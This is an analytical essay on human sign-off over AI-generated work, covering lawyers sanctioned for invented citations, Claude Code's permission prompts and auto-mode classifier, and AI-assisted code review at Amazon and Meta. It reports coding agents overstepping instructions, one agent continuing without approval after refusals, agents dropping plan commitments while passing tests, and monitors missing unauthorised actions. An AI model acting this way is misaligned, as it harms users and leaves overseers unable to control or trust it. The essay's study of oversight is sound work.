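Some of the growth in recorded cases reflects the effort put into finding them. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, wrote in April 2026 that the database had grown from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, but it had only just started when that year began. Charlotin's coverage is also best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the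 United Kingdom by October.

Nobody can work out an error rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI. If the number of such filings grew tenfold while the cases grew fivefold, the number of cases per filing would have halved. The database also doesn't show what share of errors signers catch, because it leaves out the errors that lawyers fixed before filing and those that nobody has found.

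The problem is widespread and extends beyond careless solo practitioners and free chatbots. Among cases involving American lawyers in which the tool is known, Vaquill AI found about 57 that mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model and 30 to 40 that named a product made for lawyers. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that specialised legal research tools gave false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The tools have probably improved since then.

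Charlotin does not think the number of cases is very large, "all things considered". Given how many documents courts receive, he is probably right about invented citations, which are also the easiest errors to find.

### Which errors a signer can find

A false citation can look convincing. In a *Report and Recommendation*, a federal magistrate judge described one from a July 2025 brief. The case number was real, but that case had different parties and had never been assigned to the judges whose initials appeared in the citation. A reader could not detect the error by glancing at the page, but could find it immediately by looking up the case.

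*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) separates four kinds of mistake and describes what catches each. The times below are for a hypothetical brief with 40 citations, assuming one minute for each lookup and 15 minutes to read the relevant part of a decision.

| Mistake | What catches it | Time for 40 citations |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation | 40 minutes |
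| A court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks later rulings | 40 minutes |
| The case does not support the point | Reading the case | 10 hours |
| The brief gives up or leaves out a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No fixed limit |

Software can check almost instantly whether a cited case exists. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, has a tool that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. A lawyer who uses it is relying on a second machine, but only to look something up, whereas the models that rated ChatGPT's medical advice had to make a judgment. So a lawyer who signs a filing with invented cases has almost no excuse, because the citations could have been checked.

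Ten hours of reading is a much larger burden, though still possible in most cases, and the Delaware Chancery case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows why the reading matters. The plaintiffs' lawyers used AI to revise a brief, and their opponents found invented quotations in it. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law.

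One sentence, for example, cited a real decision to support the claim that people who manage a company almost always have a financial stake aligned with its interests. Will found no such claim in the decision, which was about spending corporate funds for personal benefit. A citation lookup would not have caught the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer who signed the brief had led his firm's trial of the AI tool and chaired its AI subcommittee. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. Brinsa also reports that the court did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

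The term "moral crumple zone" doesn't fit this signer well, even though the signer paid and the firm did not, because the signer had more control over the firm's use of AI than almost anyone else there. It would better fit a junior lawyer if a partner set the deadline and the court fined only the junior.

The last kind of mistake is the hardest to find because the signer has to notice something that is missing. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points the client did not need to give up. The signer also can't confirm a sentence such as "no court in this state has allowed such a claim" by reading every case in the brief, and has to repeat the search. A summary of a long factual record is no easier to check, since reading a 5,000-page record at two minutes a page would take 167 hours.

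Partners have always signed briefs without reading the whole record, but they could usually assume that an associate had read it, and could ask that associate why an argument had been dropped. If an AI wrote the draft and the associate only tidied it up, perhaps nobody on the client's side has read the sources, and the partner's signature would look no different.

Opposing lawyers have good reason to expose an invented case, but no reason to point out a mistaken concession that helps them. The client may then lose without ever learning why, and the error is unlikely to appear in Charlotin's database. Existing rulings mostly concern false citations and quotations, so it remains unclear how much of the rest of a filing a signer must check for an inquiry to be "reasonable".

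One sanctioned lawyer, Maren Bam, has called the standard "frankly unworkable", according to ABA Journal's *Court rejects monetary sanctions for AI-generated fake cases*. She objects to treating every invented citation as an automatic violation when real law supports the same argument. Her complaint is weak for citations, because anyone could look them up. It would be much stronger if courts punished lawyers for every omission in a long AI-assisted brief.

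### Whether strict rules have changed behaviour

When *Mata* became news in 2023, the programmer Simon Willison expected the story to deter other lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. The lawyers' cases in the table support his later view, although many more lawyers were using AI by then.

Even a personal warning does not always work. The Daily Record (2026) reports that a judge criticised a Maryland lawyer in October 2025 for filing briefs with invented material, and that within months another judge was demanding explanations for new false citations in that lawyer's filings. In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent case more than a year after *Ayinde*. According to an extract posted by guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, the Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer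 that appeared during an internet search. A policy that controls access to chatbots would do little to stop lawyers from relying on such answers.

Robert reports that the number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though he may still find more cases from recent months. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the signature rules have contributed little to the decline.

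Small penalties might explain why the rules have not had more effect. In Vaquill AI's analysis, only 158 of the 587 cases with American lawyers involved a payment, and the median payment was $3,000. For a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour, looking up 40 citations costs $200. Skipping the lookup would save money on average only if the chance of having to pay $3,000 were below one in 15.

A lawyer who files AI-drafted work without checking it also risks embarrassment, an angry client and sometimes a severe penalty. In Oregon, two lawyers had to pay $110,000 in fines and legal fees, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Few lawyers would knowingly take that risk to save 40 minutes. Those who skip the check more likely trust the tool or assume that a colleague has checked, and larger fines will do little to correct those beliefs.

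Some courts are therefore trying to get more people to check citations. Florida's court rules now require filings to include verification that the authorities cited exist and are cited accurately, according to the UNC Law Library. Judges have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice false citations in their opponents' briefs. In at least two cases, judges refused to award legal fees or other relief to lawyers who had not reported such errors, according to the ABA Journal.

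The rules may have more influence on what lawyers do after an error comes to light. In 2026 a federal appeals court fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had signed briefs without checking the citations, and only later admitted that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission. The judges indicated that the lawyers might have received a lighter penalty if they had admitted this earlier, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a patent case in Delaware, a lawyer told the court himself that his use of AI had put errors into a joint brief, and the judge, Choe-Groves, declined to sanction him. Such leniency weakens the incentive to check before filing, but it gives lawyers who discover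 a mistake good reason to report it before a judge relies on it.

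## Approving a coding agent's actions one at a time

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and change files and run commands on a computer. A programmer who uses one may have to approve its actions dozens or hundreds of times a day while it works, whereas a lawyer signs a finished brief once. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic stopped asking for most of these approvals by default in its agent, Claude Code. It published evidence that an automated check catches far more dangerous commands than people do.

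### What a permission prompt asks

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode Claude Code can read files without asking, but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user approves or rejects each proposed action, and so has a chance to stop the agent from doing more than they wanted. In one example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a project. The agent tried to delete branches from the remote server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

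Many approval prompts are hard to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example in a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that did not show what the command would do to their files, with a few reports involving both.

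Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so this rate does not prove carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence of it. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and almost all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

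People who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is usually called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to supervise the agent while also trying to do their own work. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48 per cent of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approved by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are. One practitioner complained that reading prompts defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

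### The check that replaced the prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a replacement for approving each action by hand, as an optional research preview. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval, since the user can review and undo those edits later. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. The classifier first runs a quick check that tends to block actions, then a slower check on any action the first one blocked.

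When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions on 14 August, though anyone can switch back.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

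The testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
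| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would stop 943, or 89.6 per cent. The classifier alone stops 89.0 per cent, so adding the testers stops six more commands, about half a percentage point, and requires 1,053 people to answer every prompt in their sessions. The testers alone stop 143, so adding the classifier stops 800 more.

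Testers caught 13.6 per cent of all the commands. If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, we would expect them to have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past it, but they caught six. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so the two checks tended to fail together, much like those at Sullivan & Cromwell.

The calculation assumes that adding a classifier would not change how people behave. They might read even less carefully, knowing that the classifier was also checking, or they might do better if they saw only a few prompts.

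Testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the natural explanation, although testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing the planted command may also have clicked faster from the start.

### How far the result travels

The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than someone working on a live product. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic, which chose the test, sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let the agent run for longer. It advertises that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. These factors don't account for the whole gap of 800 to 6, but 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of what a programmer would catch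 on their own project.

Other experiments found much higher rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions. They had plain-language descriptions, few prompts and no other work to do, and overreach was common enough to keep them alert. They probably approved some of the overreach deliberately, since 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it announce the trip publicly.

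Better information also helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 people requests to review, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. With a screen that restated the user's instructions and explained the action's consequences, they approved 24 per cent. Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts, and the benefit of arranging them well was uncertain.

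The better screen, though, raised the median decision time from about 16 seconds to 33. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take a programmer 55 minutes, and few people would keep that up for long when almost every command is safe.

Asking less often might therefore work better than explaining every request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending them more actions can make the system less safe. Yan's experiment does not directly support this. In one group, a model handled the routine actions and cut the prompts from 18 to 10, but still passed all seven overreaching actions to the participant. Participants in this group blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions, no better than those who saw all 18 prompts, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

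The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study tested whether people notice danger. The classifier's known weakness is in judging what the user has authorised. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. A request to tidy up a code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, so an attentive user, who already knows, might add more in such cases than the six catches suggest.

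### Rejecting plans and rejecting actions

Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of individual actions, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39 per cent of plans. In plan mode, the agent studies the project and describes what it intends to do before changing anything. The user makes one decision, at a natural pause, about a plan in ordinary language. They can compare the plan with what they wanted without working out what a line of code would do.

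This suggests that people exercise more judgment over plans, but the 39 per cent figure does not measure how often they catch errors. Nobody planted errors in these plans, and people may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. The menu in Claude Code makes this easy, because the alternative to approval is "No, keep planning". Plans also give people more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

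Plan review can become a formality too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they did not fully understand. The researchers then asked 16 developers to plan two features each, one with an agent's ordinary plan mode and one with Waypoint, a tool for commenting on specific parts of a plan. In 7 of the 32 sessions, the developer raised no questions and requested no changes. Developers made more requests about what the software should do and how to test it when they used Waypoint, but they spent an average of 18 minutes reviewing and revising a plan, compared with 8 in the ordinary plan mode.

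An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Felder and colleagues found that agents kept only 11 of the 18 commitments that developers had added to ordinary plans. With Waypoint, the agents kept 31 of 33. One agent working from an ordinary plan passed every test of the required behaviour but left out the planned web and mobile changes. Someone therefore still has to review the finished code.

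Some harm can't be seen in either the plan or the individual action. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful user would find no reason in the permission request to refuse it. The user is therefore more like Herbert, who could not see the bias in his hiring software, than like a lawyer who skipped a citation check.

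*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the ways to go beyond simple approval prompts. Both would focus human attention where mistakes matter most. Refusing a single action gives less control than it appears to, because the agent may try another way to reach the same goal. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, after which the agent stopped requesting approval and carried on. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

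### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

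These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often each mode causes harm. If the safety system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto sessions, the published percentages would mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful auto sessions, reversing the comparison. Anthropic does not report what share of each kind of session it flagged.

Users also chose their own modes. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious, so manual sessions might contain more serious harm even if people reviewed them well. The real sessions are consistent with the experiment but add little evidence beyond it.

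### When nobody approved the action

When an agent runs a harmful command in auto mode, no person has approved it, so nobody can be asked why they did, as a user in Manual mode could. The user set the task and gave the agent access to the files, while Anthropic built the agent and the classifier and chose the default. Some users will have picked auto mode, and others will have started in it after a brief notice.

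Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which the company says covers Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, makes users responsible for "all Actions" the service takes on their behalf, without distinguishing those they approved from those they never saw. Users accept these actions at their own risk. The company limits its total liability to $100 or six months of fees, whichever is greater, much like the cap that Utah asked Doctronic to lift. Users must also cover the company's costs from claims over their use of the service.

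Under the terms, users should also not rely on actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". In auto mode, users can usually check an action only after the agent has taken it. That is enough if the agent edited a file that can be restored from an earlier version, but it doesn't help if the agent deleted a database that had no backup.

One can reasonably argue that the user should pay, because the user knows what the files are worth, decides what the agent can reach, and can keep backups. But Anthropic, like the maker of LumineticsCore, is better placed to know the error rate and spread the cost. Anthropic would also struggle to argue that an ordinary user should have watched every command, because it has published evidence that people who watch catch few of the dangerous ones.

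The terms govern only what the user and the company owe each other, and only as far as local law allows. A shop customer whose records the agent deletes has not agreed to these terms and would probably turn to the shop first. The shop may then blame the programmer who was running the agent.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. This advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6 per cent catch rate. It makes more sense if users see only a few important requests and have time to investigate them, but working in Manual mode all day would bring back the stream of routine prompts. Anthropic also lets users write "ask rules" naming particular commands, such as sending code to a shared repository, that always require their approval, even in auto mode. The classifier can then handle the routine commands. Users who approve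 one of the named commands without reading it can much less easily blame approval fatigue, because they asked to see it.

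## Code review at Amazon and other companies

When an engineer writes code with a coding agent, another engineer usually has to approve it before it becomes part of the company's software. This is called code review. AI has made it harder because reviewers now receive much more code, sometimes from colleagues who cannot explain what they submitted.

### Why code review used to work

A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and one or more colleagues read it, comment on it and approve or reject it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists several purposes for review, including finding defects, spreading knowledge of the code and giving a team shared ownership of it. After a good review, at least two people should be able to explain a change if it later causes trouble.

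This was practical for companies because code took longer to write than to read. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and one to review. A team then spends a ninth of its time on review. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour and the team works the same hours, review takes half of its time, and there are four and a half times as many changes to read.

Reviewers also saved time when they knew the author, because they could skim the work of someone whose code was usually right and ask that person about anything odd. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code", because a trusted engineer's name on the code no longer shows that the engineer wrote it.

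### The December disruption and the March outage

In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an outage in one of its 39 regions that stopped Cost Explorer, the tool that shows customers what they are spending. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, caused it.

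Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or without one. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and it denied the newspaper's claim that AI had caused a second AWS outage. It introduced safeguards including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Gizmodo quotes Amazon as calling the disruption "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and responds that a person could have made the same mistake but didn't in this case. Both statements can be true. Excessive permissions do harm only when someone or something uses them, but whoever granted them controlled how much damage the agent could do, even if they couldn't predict its actions. Amazon does not say in its statement who set up the role. If it was not the engineer using Kiro, "user error"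 would make that engineer a moral crumple zone. Amazon's leadership had also set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and was tracking adoption, according to Engadget, so engineers who used the agent were doing what their managers wanted.

In the second, larger case, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for almost six hours in early March 2026, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. Customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment".

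Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's shops, then devoted part of a weekly meeting to the recent outages. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes another factor from the note, the use of generative AI in new ways for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Fortune (2026) reports that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and cites the Financial Times as having seen both versions of the note.

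The newspaper also reported that a new rule would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on any change they made with AI. Amazon disputes this, saying that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider, describes a more general tightening of review, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them.

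### How far AI was the cause

Amazon says that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

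The details strongly suggest that AI played a part in the incident. The engineer made the decision, so the AI was assisting rather than acting autonomously, but its wrong advice was still part of the cause. Amazon denied that AI wrote the code, but the briefing note referred more broadly to changes made with AI's help. The note is an early internal assessment, however, and Amazon may have found other causes when it investigated further.

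How much blame the engineer deserves depends on what the tool showed. If it linked to the wiki page and the page was visibly old, the engineer is like a lawyer who did not look up a citation. If the tool gave only its conclusion, the engineer is more like Herbert, whose hiring software gave him a ranking without reasons. In either case, other people had left the wiki out of date and built systems in which one mistake could spread.

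The best argument for the reported sign-off rule is that a senior engineer might have known the wiki was wrong. But the rule would give the extra work to the people with the least time to spare. Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of six juniors, each of whom submits two AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes half an hour. The reviews would take six hours a day, or nine if AI raised the juniors' output by half.

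### An Amazon security leader on repeated approvals

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that human approval of AI agents is not necessarily the gold standard. He told The Register that people who repeatedly have to approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that he compared these reviewers to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Similarly, testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

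Brandwine was talking about repeated approvals of small actions, which people make much faster than they review a finished change, so his argument does not directly count against the peer review Amazon introduced after December. It would apply to senior engineers if they had a steady stream of AI-assisted changes to review.

He proposes "accountability end to end" instead. Each of Amazon's agents has its own identity, and the logs record which person it was acting for. If his agent writes a script that causes an outage, he said, "that's still my responsibility". This system makes it easy to find a person to ask and gives people a reason to limit what their agents can access, but they don't learn any more about what the agent did. A vice president who chooses an agent and its permissions can reasonably accept responsibility for the result, but a junior engineer whose managers are tracking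 AI adoption has less choice.

Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, so it gains if customers stop requiring a person to approve each step. That is a reason to look for evidence from outside Amazon, though it does not make Brandwine wrong about attention, which he has been speaking about since 2017.

### How much more there is to review

The clearest figures on workload come from Meta, which owns Facebook. In a single year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent and the average change that people submitted grew by 106 per cent, according to Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. They attribute more than 80 per cent of the increase to AI agents. If both averages describe the same body of work, each developer now produces about three times as much code:

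1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1

A reviewer who reads at the same speed as before would need three hours for work that used to take one. Adams and colleagues report that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, but they don't say by how much. They also report that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

Other companies have handed more of their code-writing to AI. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026. This figure does not measure how much of the code a person read.

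Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-written code became common, 56 per cent said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47 per cent said more often than before and 19 per cent said less often. About half said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change. One engineer said that when they asked a colleague why the code did something, he replied that the AI had done it and he had left it like that. Another complained that there was now "zero responsibility on the authors".

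These are impressions, and only 9 per cent of the people invited gave usable answers. Developers with long queues may have been keener to reply. More encouragingly, respondents said that authors ignored their comments less often than before, and they reported no clear change in how often code broke the team's conventions.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, found a similar level of understanding among reviewers in a smaller survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding that people cannot keep up. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, but 58 per cent said they understand what such code is meant to do without understanding every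 detail. Another 11 per cent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

### Evidence that reviewers are still reading

It would be easy to conclude that reviewers have mostly given up and now approve whatever arrives. The largest study so far suggests otherwise. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use records from a company that tracks engineering work for its clients. Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, so the two Harvard economists could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet started. Their November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises its results:

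| Measure | Change after adopting coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +36% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56% |
| Comments per change | +39% |
| Finished tasks | +14% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The results support the claim that review has become a bottleneck, since firms wrote much more code but finished only slightly more work. They count against the claim that this bottleneck has turned review into a formality. Woodruff, a programmer, had written days earlier that most teams under this pressure end up rubber-stamping changes and shipping code that breaks more often. He withdrew both statements after reading the paper.

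Chen and Stratton also estimate that firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it, which raised the labour spent on review by 43 per cent. Lines of code grew by almost exactly as much, so reviewers at these firms put in about as much effort per line as before. At Meta, maintaining the same effort per line would have meant tripling the time spent on review.

A change may wait longer because the reviewer is busy rather than reading carefully. The extra comments are better evidence of care, but reviewers who were no more careful than before would also comment more on worse code. Woodruff adds that firms paying to track their engineers are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are not the same as outages, on which the paper has no data. One of the 21 engineers the economists interviewed did mention outages from AI-generated code. That engineer's company now requires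 senior approval for all such code, much like the rule reported at Amazon.

An average review rate can also hide failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects used in AI research. Since early 2024, about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI have received a review. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Among accounts that submitted very large volumes of code, however, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Review therefore seems to have remained common for ordinary contributors and failed for the heaviest ones, although the study measured only whether a review took place, not how good it was.

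The pressure to review faster will probably grow. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 58 per cent by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341 per cent if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that managers who see those figures will set targets for approval times. Reviewers can meet such a target by understanding code faster or by reading less of it, and managers could not tell which from the approval times.

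### Letting a second AI approve the code

Some companies already use AI to do part of their code review. In the LeadDev survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code that those same agents wrote. According to Newman and colleagues, the company StrongDM goes further and instructs its agents that humans must not review the code at all.

An AI reviewer can find mistakes. Among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed about using AI for review, 78 per cent thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4 per cent thought it had made them worse. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty handling the volume of reviews than those who didn't, most likely because people with long queues tend to turn to AI.

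*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises the more basic question of what independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it. Two copies of the same model may misunderstand a request in the same way, in which case the approval adds almost no evidence. Using a different model for the review would help, as would giving the reviewing model information that the first one lacked.

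Meta has the most developed system, a program called RADAR that approves some code changes without a human reading them. A change written by AI must first pass fixed rules that exclude, among other things, open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a serious failure, and a language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that all of it is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. A change that passes is added to the codebase after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

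By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and let through about 332,000. The changes it reviewed caused serious failures at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often.

Most of this gap may come from how Meta selects the changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags the riskiest 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that go on to cause a serious failure. In that example, the flagged changes are more than 13 times as likely as the rest to cause a serious failure, even before review. For some changes, RADAR also requires that the AI source has caused no serious failures in the previous 60 days. The comparison shows that Meta can identify safe changes, but not that RADAR reviews them better than a person would. Adams and colleagues also report that experts examined the failures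 and deemed none of them "detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a human would have missed them too.

Nobody is better able to explain an individual change under RADAR, since nobody has read it, but it is easier to say who answers for the policy. Meta relaxed one of its limits so that the safest 50 per cent of changes could qualify, up from 25 per cent, and monitored what happened. Whoever decided this knew that more code would go in unread, much as Cigna's officials knew how many nerve tests their list would reject. For routine work such as deleting unused code, having someone answer for the policy seems good enough. RADAR also gives reviewers more time for riskier changes, and if they use it for that, it indirectly helps them to answer for those changes.

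LeadDev asked survey respondents who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The person who requested the change was named by 48 per cent, and the person who approved it by 14 per cent, although the scenario does not mention a human approver. The remaining 38 per cent chose neither. The requester decided that the change should be made, but may never have seen any of the code.

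CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes go out without human review, but that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review lose the right to skip it until their record improves. This gives engineers a reason to judge risk honestly, but it works only if the company can trace defects to the changes that caused them. Only 22 per cent of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach users.

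### Smaller changes, tests and rollback

Of the common remedies, smaller changes do the most to restore somebody's ability to answer for the code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60 per cent said they now face oversized changes more often, and 13 per cent said less often. A reviewer can usually follow 200 lines and ask the author about them, but can rarely do this with 2,000. However, splitting a 2,000-line change into ten parts leaves just as much to read, and the parts may interact in ways that no single part shows. Woodruff therefore recommends generating less code and having authors review their own AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to. This would restore the author's understanding as well as the reviewer's.

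Tests mainly reduce the harm. An automated test runs the code and checks that it gives the expected result, as thoroughly on the thousandth change as on the first, but it can only check what somebody thought of. One engineer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have spoiled how nearly everyone viewed their email. The team realised this only after approving it. If the same AI writes the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

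Tests can also help people answer for code they have not fully read, provided they decide what to test. An engineer who specifies that a refund must never exceed the original payment, and sees the test pass, knows something important about the code without having followed every line. Reviewers already seem to be moving in this direction. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by the time each one takes, and running the code ranked about one place higher when AI had written it.

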